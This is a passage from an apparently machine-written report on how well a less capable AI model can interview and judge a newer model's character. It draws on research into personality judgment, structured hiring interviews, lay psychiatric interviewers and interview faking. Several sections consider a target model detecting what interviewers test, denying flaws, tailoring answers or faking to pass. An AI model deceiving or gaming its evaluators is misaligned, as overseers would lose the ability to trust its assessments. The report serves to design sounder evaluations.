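| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Emotional stability | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Strangers can judge a person's extraversion to some extent, because people display it in how they talk and act, but can tell almost nothing about emotional stability, which is largely a matter of private worries. Friends and relatives are no more intelligent as a group than strangers, but they judge both traits much better because they have seen more of the person and the person confides in them.

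Frequent contact isn't enough to judge character well. Colleagues see each other all the time, but they judge most traits only a little more accurately than strangers do. Developers who know a model mainly through work may likewise know its character only as well as a colleague would, and less well than a friend would, even after thousands of hours of programming with it.

Connelly and Ones also estimated how accurately observers would judge personality if they detected and used every cue available to them perfectly. For emotional stability, the correlation would be 0.80 for relatives but only 0.22 for strangers, so even a perfect judge would learn little about this trait from what strangers see.

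The judge still matters. When Connelly and Ones combined all types of observer, the same estimate was high for every trait, between 0.71 and 0.82. Cues to each trait were available, so the overall differences between traits came mainly from how well individual observers noticed and interpreted them. The study didn't measure the observers' intelligence or compare easily read targets with hard-to-read ones, so it doesn't show how much a better judge would have helped.

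Agreeableness is especially relevant to AI models because it covers warmth and consideration for others. Connelly and Ones found that it is hard to judge more because observers differ in what they find likeable, even when they know the person well, than because people hide their unpleasant side. A more intelligent judge would not remove that disagreement, though a clearer definition of the trait might.

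When a trait is hard to observe, judges tend to assume the person is typical. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* (2021), distinctive accuracy, which measures how well judges see the ways a person differs from the average, was 0.16 for easily observed characteristics and 0.08 for hard ones, while judges' reliance on the average person's profile rose from 0.43 to 0.85. A model interviewing its successor could make the same mistake by assuming the successor is like earlier models where it can't tell. Its report would then be accurate about the traits the models share but wrong about the changes the developer wanted to find.

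### From people to models

The size of the effect is the least safe thing to carry over. Nearly all the studies in De Kock and colleagues' review used college students, who differ less in ability than people at large, and a narrow range makes a correlation look weaker. A standard correction estimates the correlation R in a group whose ability varies u times as much as in the original sample, where the correlation was r:

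R = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r at 0.18 and u at 2, R is 0.34, so intelligence could matter considerably more between a weak and a strong model than between two students. But the formula assumes that accuracy keeps rising with ability at the same rate, which Smither and Reilly's result calls into question. Nobody knows what value of u to use either, because points on a capability index can't be converted into differences between students.

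The studies also vary the judge's ability without making the target more intelligent than the judge. A person in a video gives every judge the same answers, but a capable model in a live interview can adapt to the interviewer. It may also be guarded because it has worked out what the questions are for.

A deeper objection is that human judges share a psychology with the people they judge. You know what embarrassment feels like, so you can guess why someone has changed the subject. You also know that anxious people are rarely calm, but on Meyer and colleagues' questionnaire the two traits tended to go together in language models, so a good judge of people would have misread them. Knowing which traits go together was the most useful part of dispositional intelligence among the 146 managers, and it may be the part that transfers worst to judging models.

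However, people can sometimes judge accurately without sharing a psychology with what they judge. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* describes any judgment that relies on cues. Each cue is related, strongly or weakly, to what is being judged, and the judge gives each cue a certain weight. The judgment is accurate when the weights match the strength of those relationships. The model applies to predicting tomorrow's temperature as well as an applicant's future grades (Brunswik Society, 2025). A forecaster can learn which signs precede a warm day even though the weather has no psychology.

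An interviewer could learn the signs of a model's character in the same way, and has some advantages over someone judging people. A developer can put the same model through thousands of situations, record what it does, and check which interview answers went with which behavior. The interviewer and target may also have more in common than two human strangers, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 do. That similarity could help the older model interpret the newer one, but the two might also share blind spots.

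Interviews with models usually take place in text. This may be a further handicap, but the evidence is limited and comes from judgments of people. Connelly and Ones found that strangers agreed least about a person when they had only text to go on. For emotional stability, the correlation between two such strangers' ratings was 0.09, compared with 0.30 for strangers who could see and hear the person. But the text figure comes from only four samples, and strangers' agreement with the person's own view hardly depended on the medium. Text also leaves out a person's face and voice, which are informative, but it includes most of what there is to observe about a language model.

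The four steps transfer best from people to AI models because they assume so little about minds. A judge can't use relevant behavior that the target never shows, whether the target is a person or a program. A guarded model will probably limit a strong judge more than an open model will limit a weak one, though nobody has measured how much models vary in this respect, as Human and Biesanz did for people. Tests of AI judges that differ in capability from their targets give more direct evidence of how much ability a judge needs.

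A developer could also test whether dispositional intelligence, here knowledge of how models behave, matters more than general intelligence. It could give an older model many transcripts of other models, with records of what those models later did, and ask it to predict a new target's behaviour. A newer model would make the same predictions without the records. If the older model did better, the developer could improve a weak interviewer by giving it such material, without waiting for a stronger one.

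## Can a fixed script make up for an unskilled interviewer?

A script partly makes up for an interviewer's lack of skill. On the latest estimates, structured job interviews predict performance about twice as well as unstructured ones. In large psychiatric surveys, interviewers with no clinical training have read out fixed questions. They cover the same topics every time, but they often disagree with clinicians about who is ill.

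### Structured hiring interviews

In a structured hiring interview, the employer works out what the job requires and asks every candidate the same questions about it, such as what they did the last time a customer complained. The interviewer may prompt only in set ways and scores each answer on an anchored scale. A formula, often a plain average, then combines the scores.

The overall impression left by a free conversation, or unstructured interview, can be worth very little. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes how a new law in 1979 forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of medical training and one further year, they had done as well as the students the school had originally chosen.

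*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a summary of 85 years of research, was for a long time the standard source of figures on hiring interviews. It put the correlation between interview ratings and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor, at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Both figures are based on *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which pooled 245 correlations from more than 86,000 people.

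The correlations that researchers had actually observed were lower, at 0.28 and 0.21. Two corrections raised them. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which hides part of any real relationship, and allowing for this gave 0.37 and 0.27. The other was the correction for a narrow range, the same one that applied to the studies of college students. If an employer hires only the people who interview well, the employees' interview scores will be bunched together. McDaniel and colleagues took the spread among applicants to be 1.47 times the spread among employees. For structured interviews, the formula then gives

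(1.47 × 0.37) / √(1 + 0.37² × (1.47² − 1)) ≈ 0.51

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) accepts the first correction and rejects the second. The 1.47 came from only 14 studies, but McDaniel and colleagues applied it to all 245 correlations. In most hiring research, psychologists interview people who already have the job and whom the employer chose by some other method, so interview scores have nearly their full range. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the right correction in such studies usually adds less than 10%, whereas the old one added about 40%. They dropped the correction for these data because they preferred to risk a slight underestimate rather than a large overestimate. After including a newer meta-analysis, they arrived at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

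Judging by the squared correlations, structured interviews account for about 18% of the variation in performance and unstructured ones for about 4%. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) used different corrections for range and for journals' tendency to publish favourable results, and questioned whether structured interviews are more valid at all. The revised estimates are newer and rest on persuasive reasoning about range, but they aren't precise, because they change so much with the choice of correction.

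Schmidt and Hunter's summary also reports that scores from unstructured interviews correlated 0.38 with candidates' intelligence, and scores from structured ones 0.30. An interviewer who chats freely may partly be rating how clever the candidate seems. So for an employer who already had intelligence test scores, adding an unstructured interview raised validity only from 0.51 to 0.55, while adding a structured one raised it to 0.63. These combined figures rest on the old corrections and are probably too high, but the contrast matters when assessing a highly capable model, because an interviewer that mistakes fluent answers for good character will overrate it.

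All these averages compare kinds of interview regardless of who conducted them, so they don't show whether a poor interviewer gains more from a script than a good one. That would make sense, because a script makes an interview depend less on skill, but the benefit of a script could also come from preventing good interviewers from improvising badly.

### Interviews with random answers

Dana and colleagues tested whether interviewers would notice if the answers were random. In their first study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. A third of the interviewers could ask anything they liked. The rest could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In half of these restricted interviews, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers after a break in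 the middle.

The random answers followed a rule based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet (A to M, or N to Z), the interviewee answered yes, and otherwise no. "Do you often miss class?" would therefore get a yes, and "Do you often skip class?" a no. The rule also kept the two answers in reasonable balance. If a share p of the interviewer's words begin with a letter from A to M, the chance of a yes is

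P(yes) = p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.7, for example, 58% of the answers would be yes.

Some interviewees expected their random answers to give them away, but no interview broke down. The interviewers then rated on a four-point scale whether they had learned something valuable for their prediction. The average was 3.31 after random answers, 3.00 after honest answers to the same kind of question, and 3.12 after free conversation. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the interviewers felt about equally well informed in all three cases.

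Dana and colleagues call this *sensemaking*. People can build a coherent story from almost any answers, and an interviewer who chooses the questions can keep asking until the story makes sense. In one of their examples, a job candidate thought she had arrived five minutes early. The panel thought she was 25 minutes late and admired her composure. Nobody asked her about it, and she got the job.

The interviews also made the predictions worse. Before making a prediction, each interviewer was told the interviewee's previous average grade and that it was the best single predictor available. If the interviewers had simply repeated that number, their predictions would have correlated 0.65 with the students' later grades. Their predictions after an interview correlated 0.31. Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a student they hadn't met, using only background information, and these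 predictions correlated 0.61. Useless detail from the interviews seems to have drawn attention away from the previous average, an effect known as *dilution*.

In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. After making their predictions, they learned that half of the recordings contained random answers and guessed which kind they had seen. They recognised 29 of the 32 honest interviews but also judged 19 of the 32 random ones honest. Their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). Finally, the researchers described the set-up to 169 other students, and 57% said they would rather have a random interview than none before making a prediction.

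People feel as well informed after random answers as after honest ones, and this is the firmer of the two findings because it held for both interviewers and watchers. The harm to accuracy appeared only in the first study, which had five interviewees, and it depended on the interviewers already having a very good predictor. Developers often have one too, so a developer with extensive records of what a model does could predict its conduct less accurately after adding a free-ranging interview. One precaution is to score the records and the interview separately and combine the scores with a formula, as structured hiring does.

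The study also shows that restricting the answers is not enough to make an interview structured. Interviewers who got honest yes-or-no answers predicted no better than those who talked freely. They still made up their own questions and rarely had reason to ask the same thing twice. A script could have exposed the random answers by asking about both "miss class" and "skip class", just as a personality questionnaire with reversed statements exposes a model that agrees with everything.

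### Lay interviewers in psychiatry

Psychiatrists adopted scripts because experts disagreed about diagnoses. *Implementing the semi-structured interview Kiddie-SADS-PL into an in-patient adolescent clinical setting* reports that clinicians of the same profession, working in the same clinic, often reached different diagnoses from exactly the same information. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which set out explicit criteria for most disorders. Once the criteria were written down, it seemed possible for someone other than a psychiatrist to check them.

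In 1981 Robins and colleagues introduced the Diagnostic Interview Schedule for this purpose. The interviewer reads out set questions and records the answers, and a computer works out the diagnosis. For depression, the interviewer might ask whether the person has ever felt sad nearly every day for two weeks. If so, the interviewer asks about symptoms such as changes in sleep, appetite and concentration. The computer then checks whether there are enough symptoms for a diagnosis, so the interviewer doesn't need to know what depression is.

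Scripts of this kind do make lay interviewers consistent. The British Clinical Interview Schedule originally relied on expert judgment. A revised version replaced that judgment with rules, and lay interviewers using it were as reliable as psychiatrists in two reliability studies reported in *Measuring psychiatric disorder in the community* (1992).

Two American studies published in 1985 checked diagnoses from the Diagnostic Interview Schedule against clinicians' own assessments of people in the general population. Helzer and colleagues had clinicians work through a checklist of the DSM-III criteria, and Anthony and colleagues used a standardised psychiatric examination. *A general population comparison of the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI)* (Brugha, Jenkins and colleagues, 2001) describes the agreement in both studies as poor.

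Results were no better with psychiatric patients. In *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis* (1987), lay interviewers used the schedule to question 220 patients. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.14 between the resulting diagnoses and those in the patients' charts, and ranged from −0.03 to 0.39 across 13 diagnoses. Agreement was worst for phobias, because patients overstated their fears. Some of the errors were probably in the charts, since clinicians often disagree with one another, but the phobia result points to a weakness in the script. A person who says yes to a question about fear of heights may mean that heights make them uneasy or that they can't climb a staircase, and a lay interviewer who can't ask which will record a yes either way.

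The Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) succeeded the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and kept most of its features. Interviewers may repeat a question but not rephrase it, and the respondent in effect decides whether a symptom is present. Brugha and colleagues compared the CIDI with the SCAN, in which a clinically trained interviewer starts from suggested wording, keeps probing until satisfied, and then makes that decision.

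The study was more careful than those of the 1980s. The researchers screened 860 adults in Leicestershire, England, and excluded those with too few symptoms to have a disorder. Of the rest, 172 completed both interviews, in random order and no more than two weeks apart. Neither interviewer knew the other's result. Two physicians with at least three years in clinical psychiatry conducted the SCAN interviews. The table shows how many people each interview identified as having had a disorder in the past month.

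| Disorder | Both interviews | CIDI only | SCAN only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent mild depression (dysthymia) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Social phobia | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Specific phobia | 12 | 21 | 9 | 0.35 |
| Panic disorder | 5 | 13 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Depressive episode | 3 | 16 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0 | 17 | 3 | −0.03 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0 | 8 | 3 | −0.03 |
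| Any depressive or anxiety disorder studied | 33 | 32 | 11 | 0.43 |

The CIDI found many more cases than the physicians did. For generalised anxiety disorder, a state of persistent and excessive worry, it identified 17 people and the physicians identified 3 different people. The two methods still agreed on 88% of people, because neither found the disorder in most of them. The numbers for single disorders are small, so the margins of error are wide (−0.02 to 0.42 for a depressive episode). The result for all the disorders combined is firmer. Taking the SCAN as correct, Brugha and colleagues calculated that if a survey using the CIDI found these disorders in 9% of the population, the correct figure would be about 6.2%.

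Some older studies look more favourable partly because they measure agreement differently. In 1985 Spitznagel and Helzer recommended a statistic called Yule's Y for disorders that are very rare or very common. With a people whom neither interview identifies, d whom both identify, and b and c whom only one identifies, it is

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

For the depressive episodes in the table, Y is 0.51 and kappa is 0.20. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, tested the claim that Y depends less than kappa on how common a disorder is. The claim did not hold in data from 370 drug users, and they advise using kappa for most purposes.

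### Why lay interviewers and clinicians disagree

The two interviews probably disagreed mainly because of what people said and how the interviewer treated it, rather than because of the rules for turning symptoms into a diagnosis. When Brugha and colleagues rescored both interviews for depression with a single set of rules, kappa was still only 0.15.

In *Comparison of Composite International Diagnostic Interview and clinical DSM‐III‐R criteria checklist diagnoses*, Janca, Robins and colleagues had psychiatrists fill in a checklist of diagnostic criteria while watching CIDI interviews or after conducting them. Kappa between the psychiatrists' diagnoses and the computer's was 0.78. The study covered only 20 interviews, but its result differs greatly from Brugha and colleagues'. A psychiatrist and a set of rules mostly agree when they have the same answers to go on, but often disagree when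 the psychiatrist can ask further questions. A weak judge with good rules may therefore be adequate when the transcript already contains the evidence, but it seems harder to write a script that draws that evidence out.

Some of the disagreement comes from the people being interviewed. McLeod, Turnbull and Kessler (1990) compared lay and clinical interviews for depression and found that most discrepancies arose because people gave inconsistent accounts of past episodes at the two interviews, in large part because of faulty recall. Even two identical interviewers would therefore have disagreed about some of these people.

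Respondents also learn how a script works. The CIDI opens each topic with a *stem question* and goes into detail only if the answer is yes. *Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version 3.3* (Khaled, Amro and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which clinicians interviewed the same people again. Some respondents had realised that saying no to the stem questions would shorten the second interview, so they denied symptoms they had reported in the first. A model with something to hide could do the same, and a capable one might recognise the branching structure during its first interview.

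Researchers responded by telling the clinicians which stem questions each person had said yes to. The clinician then began by reminding the person of the earlier answer, which made it harder to deny. Khaled and colleagues used this method in Qatar, where medical doctors, most of them psychiatrists, telephoned 485 people who had already taken the newest version of the CIDI. At first the CIDI identified only 35% of the people whom the clinicians judged to have ever had a major depressive episode. The researchers then adjusted its scoring rules to better fit the clinicians' diagnoses, which raised the figure to 52%.

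After the adjustment, the CIDI put the share of people who had ever had a depressive episode at 14.5%, close to the clinicians' 14.7%. But the clinicians identified only about half of the same people. The totals matched because the CIDI's extra cases and missed cases cancelled out. That is good enough for a health ministry deciding how many clinics to build. But a developer assessing one model needs the right answer about that model, as a doctor does about a patient, and with a single case there are no opposite errors to cancel out a wrong answer.

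Scripts work best for plain facts. *Psychometric properties of measures of substance use* reports pooled results in which the third version of the CIDI correctly identified 91% of people with alcohol and drug problems and 99% of people without them. People can usually report how much they drink and whether they have lost a job because of it. They find it harder to say whether their worry is excessive, because they have to compare it with other people's.

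Some conditions also make it harder for people to recognise that they have them. *Hypomania*, a milder form of mania, can feel like good health and energy, so the person may not report it. *Are structured interviews truly able to detect and diagnose Bipolar II disorders* argues that surveys miss it because lay interviewers can't ask their own questions, follow up hints or talk to relatives and friends. A model might likewise describe itself as supportive without recognising that it flatters people. Asking it to comment on a bad poem might reveal the flattery, but having every interviewer ask "Do you flatter people?" in the same words won't.

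### Patients who deny their symptoms

Most comparisons of lay interviewers with clinicians check one interview against another, so when a patient deceives both interviewers, their results count as agreeing. A better standard needs evidence from outside the interview, which this report calls collateral information for both people and models.

Psychiatrists call the strictest version of such a standard LEAD, for *longitudinal, expert, all data*. Under LEAD, experienced clinicians follow the patient over time and use all available information, including medical records and accounts from relatives and ward staff.

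Kvig and Nilssen (2023), in *Does method matter*, used a standard of this kind at a hospital in northern Norway. The 55 patients were in hospital for the first time with psychotic or near-psychotic symptoms. A social worker interviewed each patient for about an hour and a half with the SCID, a structured interview based on the diagnostic manual. The social worker had experience with severely ill patients but no earlier training in psychopathology, the study of the signs of mental illness. She or he prepared with the manual, a video course and two supervised practice interviews, and a psychologist supervised every diagnosis. Separately, experienced psychiatrists and psychologists talked with the patients several times, took detailed life histories, read the records, heard from relatives, and settled each diagnosis at a case conference.

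Kappa between the social worker's diagnoses and the conference's was 0.21. An earlier study by Nordgaard and colleagues, with the same design, found 0.18. The conference diagnosed schizophrenia in 35 patients, and the social worker's interview identified 16 of them. Of the other 19, some were instead diagnosed with depression, anxiety or drug abuse, and seven received no settled diagnosis.

Denial is a likely reason. In a study by Fennig and colleagues, which Kvig and Nilssen cite, 13.7% of first-admission patients with psychosis denied all their psychotic symptoms and another 33.3% admitted only some. The SCID relies heavily on what patients say about themselves, and patients can easily answer no to many of its questions. In a long conversation, a clinician can notice that a patient's speech is disorganised or that he keeps glancing at an empty corner, even if he denies hearing voices.

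When the scripted interview found schizophrenia, it was right in 16 cases out of 17, but that accuracy depends on how common the illness was on that ward. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have schizophrenia, and that the script performs as it did in Norway, identifying 46% of those who have it and clearing 95% of those who don't. It will correctly identify 46 people and wrongly identify 45, so a positive result is right only about half the time. It will also clear 909 people, 54 of whom are ill, so a negative result lowers the chance of illness only from 10% to 6%. If a scripted interview were no better at detecting a rare fault in AI models, a developer would learn little from a negative result.

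The Norwegian study can't show how much of the failure was due to the interviewer, because the experts were more skilled than the social worker but also had far more evidence. *Methods to improve diagnostic accuracy in a community mental health setting* (Basco et al., 2000) added the evidence in steps. Two hundred outpatients had a SCID interview, a research nurse corrected the diagnoses using medical records, and a psychiatrist or psychologist then reviewed the material and saw the patient. The additional information made the diagnoses significantly more accurate. Records help an unskilled interviewer in a way that a better script can't, because they don't depend on the patient's honesty. The equivalent for a model would be logs of its past work, which an older model interviewing it could compare with its answers.

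Scripted interviews can also produce too many diagnoses. The SCID covers a long list of disorders, and about half of the Norwegian patients received at least two diagnoses from it besides the main one. Complete coverage is one of a script's main benefits, because it stops an interviewer from settling on the first plausible idea and forgetting to ask about anything else. But a person with one serious illness may say yes to questions about several others, and someone still has to work out which answers matter.

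### Personality disorders

Personality disorders come closest to what developers mean by character. They are lasting patterns in how a person thinks, feels and treats others, and people who have them often blame everyone else for the trouble. Scripts have had mixed results with these disorders, which is better than one would expect.

Hesselbrock (1999) gave 80 people two structured interviews about a week apart. For antisocial personality disorder, a pattern of deceit, aggression and disregard for others' rights, the two interviews agreed with a kappa of 0.70, about the same as for major depression (0.71) and well above social phobia (0.47). A script may work well for this disorder because many of its signs are events, such as arrests, fights and lost jobs. But both interviews relied on the same person's account, so a consistent liar would have avoided the diagnosis in both.

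Asking people who know the person is a better check. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* relied on such informants because its subjects had died. To test the method, the researchers gave structured interviews to 30 living people and, separately, to informants who knew them. Kappa for agreement on personality disorders was 0.83. That is remarkably high, since friends' and relatives' ratings of ordinary personality traits agree only modestly with people's own. But only seven of the 30 had a personality disorder, so a kappa of 0.83 amounts to about two disagreements. The informants and the people they described also both answered scripted questions, so the result doesn't show how a clinician would have judged the same people.

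Even when friends confirm a person's answers, the person may have deceived the friends too, which is why assessors of psychopathy also read criminal and medical files. Models have no friends in this sense, but a developer could put the same scripted questions to users who have worked with a model for months and compare their answers with the model's.

### Training the interviewer

A semi-structured interview falls between a fixed script and an expert's free conversation. The interviewer has set topics and definitions but may probe. This takes more skill than following a script, and beginners can learn some of it. Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993) found that relatively inexperienced clinicians could diagnose older patients reliably with the SCID, with a kappa of 0.70 for major depression and 0.77 for anxiety disorders. In a follow-up with 40 patients, Segal, Kabacoff and colleagues (1995)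 reported kappas from 0.90 for major depression down to 0.23 for substance abuse, so reliability can be poor even on a fairly factual topic.

The interviewers in the follow-up were trainees with master's degrees, and the researchers taped their interviews. Because a second rater who listens to a tape hears the same answers as the first, high agreement shows that beginners can apply the criteria consistently, but not that an expert would have drawn out the same answers. Brugha and colleagues mention that lay interviewers have learned to use even the SCAN reliably with patients, although they first have to acquire the clinical knowledge it requires. Their own two physicians took a five-day course and then practised until their ratings fully matched those of senior trainers.

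An older model could receive similar training before it interviews a newer one. Anthropic's automated interviews already fix the opening question and leave the follow-ups to the interviewer. A SCAN-style version would add a definition of each trait, examples of answers that do and don't meet it, and an instruction to keep probing until the interviewer can decide. If the target said that it "values transparency" about its mistakes, an interviewer following a fixed script would record a yes and move on, while a trained interviewer would ask whom it would tell about a mistake and how soon. Like the two physicians, the interviewer could first practise until its ratings were accurate, using models with known records.

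## How often do skilled interviewees fool the interviewer?

Most job candidates bend the truth in interviews, and interviewers are poor at noticing. Training interviewers to keep probing, as SCAN users do, may not solve the problem. In one experiment, candidates faked more when the interviewer asked follow-up questions.

### Honest and deceptive impression management

*Impression management* means shaping one's answers to look good to the interviewer, and it can be honest. For example, a candidate who led a successful project may mention it early and describe it well. *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) uses *faking* only for cases where a candidate consciously distorts an answer to get a better score or make a better impression. Someone who only attended the project's meetings but says she led it is faking. If she sincerely but wrongly remembers leading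 it, she is deceiving herself, so the interviewer has no lie to detect.

Honest impression management can help the interviewer because it brings out relevant evidence. Faking and self-deception both mislead the interviewer, but many researchers argue that only faking depends on the audience and the rewards. If a person's answers change when the stakes change, faking is a more likely explanation than self-deception.

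The same test could help with a language model, whose intentions nobody can observe directly. Suppose a model says it never flatters users. If it says so only when the interviewer seems to be deciding whether to release it, it is probably trying to make a good impression. If it says so to everyone and flatters people anyway, it may be wrong about itself, although a model that lied consistently would behave the same way.

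### How common faking is

Levashina and Campion wrote a questionnaire about faking in job interviews. People rate, from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"), how much they exaggerated or tailored their experience, invented it, hid problems, and insincerely agreed with or flattered the interviewer. Eighty-five students filled it in anonymously within 24 hours of a real job interview. Of these students, 99% admitted to some faking, 86% to embellishing, 75% to inventing something, and 34% to borrowing someone else's experiences or accomplishments.

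These figures appear to count anyone who admitted even a little of the behaviour, so they sound worse than they are. The average score for the group of tactics closest to lying was 1.62, which is below "to a little extent". Weiss and Feldman (2006), cited in *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, counted lies instead and found that 81% of interviewees told at least one in a 15-minute interview, with an average of about two.

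Even a little invention seemed to help candidates. Levashina and Campion later found out which of the 85 students had received a job offer or another interview. Using a statistical model, they estimated that a typical first-round candidate who neither invented experience nor hid problems had a 31% chance of success. The chance rose to 77% for candidates who invented a little and fell to 11% for those who hid problems a little. The sample is small, the result for hiding problems could be due to chance, and Levashina and Campion advise caution about the exact probabilities. But the direction of both effects is plausible, since an invented story gives the interviewer something to reward and an omission leaves a gap.

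### Why follow-up questions can backfire

In another study, Levashina and Campion tested which types of interview question lead to more faking. They interviewed 151 students, who had to do a practice interview for a course grade. Some students answered questions about past behaviour, such as how they had once won support for an idea that others opposed. The rest answered *situational* questions, such as what they would do if colleagues opposed their idea. In about half of the interviews, the interviewer asked at least one standard follow-up after every question, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" In the others, the interviewer could not ask follow-ups. The table shows the students' average faking scores, based on their anonymous self-reports.

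| Type of question | No follow-ups | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Situational | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Students faked less when asked to describe something they had done than when asked situational questions. The difference was mainly in exaggeration and ingratiation, while outright invention barely differed (1.36 for past behaviour and 1.41 for situational questions).

Follow-up questions increased every kind of faking, raising the overall average from 1.52 to 1.91. Levashina and Campion had predicted the opposite, because they expected candidates to feel that the interviewer was checking their answers. The students said afterwards that they had taken the follow-ups as hints about which answers mattered.

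Any interviewer that adapts its questions to the answers, as Anthropic's automated interviewers do, risks revealing what it is testing. Suppose a target model says it has finished a programming task, and the interviewer asks whether it told the user about the test that failed. The question reveals that the interviewer is testing disclosure, so the target can present itself as careful about disclosure for the rest of the conversation. A more capable target will probably infer more from the same question. An automated interviewer can limit this by rewinding the conversation to before it asked the revealing question.

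The experiment tested only generic follow-ups, none of which asked for a detail the interviewer could check, so it doesn't show that all follow-ups backfire. Students who had to elaborate also spoke for longer, which gave them more chances to fake even if they took no hint from the questions. *How Do Situational Cues Influence Honest and Deceptive Impression Management* (Bill, Schmitz-Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers still know little about which interview cues prompt honest or deceptive answers. An interviewer should therefore keep asking follow-ups but avoid revealing which answer it hopes for.

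### Do interviewers notice?

Self-presentation affects what interviewers think of a candidate much more than it predicts how well the candidate will work. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, pooled the research and found that impression management correlated 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with job performance ratings. These correlations correspond to about 22% of the variation in interview ratings and 2% in job performance ratings.

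Interviewers could correct for faking if they recognised it, but they usually don't. *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2015) reports five experiments in which 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices watched videos of interviews and marked impression management when they noticed it. Participants often failed to spot it, and they were worse at spotting deceptive tactics than honest ones. Experienced interviewers did no better than inexperienced ones.

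The interviewers' ratings nevertheless varied with the tactics they believed they had seen. An interviewer who marks down suspected fakers will therefore penalise some honest candidates and miss many dishonest ones. *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2014) suggests that interviewers tend to be overconfident in their ability to detect faking, so they may not notice these errors. A developer could make the same mistake by telling a judge model to distrust polished answers, since an honest and capable target will also give them.

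Structuring an interview seems to reduce the influence of self-presentation. In *Interviewers' Sensitivity to Impression Management Tactics in Structured Interviews*, interviewers gave self-presentation tactics little weight compared with job-related skills. But a structured interview still relies on the candidate's account of those skills, which a dishonest candidate can make up.

### Guessing what the interviewer wants

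To tailor an answer, a candidate must first work out what the question is meant to assess. Psychologists call this skill the *ability to identify criteria*. Suppose an interviewer tests cooperation by asking what you would do if a colleague refused to share information. A candidate who recognizes the purpose will probably describe talking to the colleague, but one who thinks the question is about leadership may describe taking charge and lose points.

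Melchers, Klehe and colleagues (2009), in *I know what you want to know*, measured how well interviewees could tell what a question was testing. They studied 92 people who were applying for jobs or about to start. Interviewers asked each person 24 questions designed to assess planning, cooperation or leadership. The interviewees then wrote down what they had thought each question was testing. According to trained raters, they fully identified the purpose of 11 questions on average, with a range from 2 to 19. People who guessed better also got better interview ratings. The correlation was 0.26 when the raters matched the guesses to the criteria, and 0.36 when the interviewees did so themselves.

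In other studies, this skill correlated with scores on various selection tests at 0.23 to 0.49, according to the review by Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*.

More intelligent people are somewhat better at identifying the criteria. The correlations in the review range from 0.20 to 0.30, so intelligence accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in this skill. Melchers and colleagues found a link with verbal reasoning (0.30 or 0.19, depending on who matched the guesses) but almost none with reasoning about shapes. Kleinmann and colleagues reanalysed earlier data in which intelligent candidates had done better in interviews, and found that intelligence no longer made a significant difference once they took the ability to identify criteria into account. Intelligent candidates may do well largely because they recognise what the interviewer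 is looking for.

Levashina and Campion, in *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (2006), propose that faking depends on a candidate's capacity, willingness and opportunity. Intelligence seems to have little to do with willingness. Ones and colleagues (1996) pooled data on 18,612 people and found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between mental ability and the tendency to give socially desirable answers. In Levashina and Campion's later work, students with better grades faked no more than others. A highly capable model isn't necessarily more inclined to deceive its interviewer than a weaker one, but if it is inclined to, it will probably be better at it.

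### Skill at guessing also predicts performance

The ability to identify criteria predicts job performance, so it is not just a source of error. Kleinmann and colleagues describe a study by Jansen and colleagues of an *assessment centre*, where assessors rate candidates on a series of simulated work tasks. Candidates' skill at guessing the criteria correlated 0.27 with their supervisors' ratings of their job performance. The assessment centre's own scores correlated only 0.21, and that correlation was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the guessing skill. The skill also explained a further 5% of the variation in performance beyond what intelligence explained. Few managers spell out everything they want, so someone who can work it out in an interview can probably do so at work.

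If candidates' skill at working out what a test measures is useful information, telling them what it measures should make the test less predictive. This happened in two studies. In one, scores from two assessment centres correlated 0.62 when both kept their criteria secret, but only 0.34 when the first announced its criteria. In the other, researchers rated how directive people were in a flight simulator and asked them a year later how directive they were in the cockpit. The correlation was 0.43 for people who hadn't known what the simulator was testing and −0.02 for those who had.

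*Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) considers a similar argument, that the skills that make someone good at faking in interviews may also help them at work.

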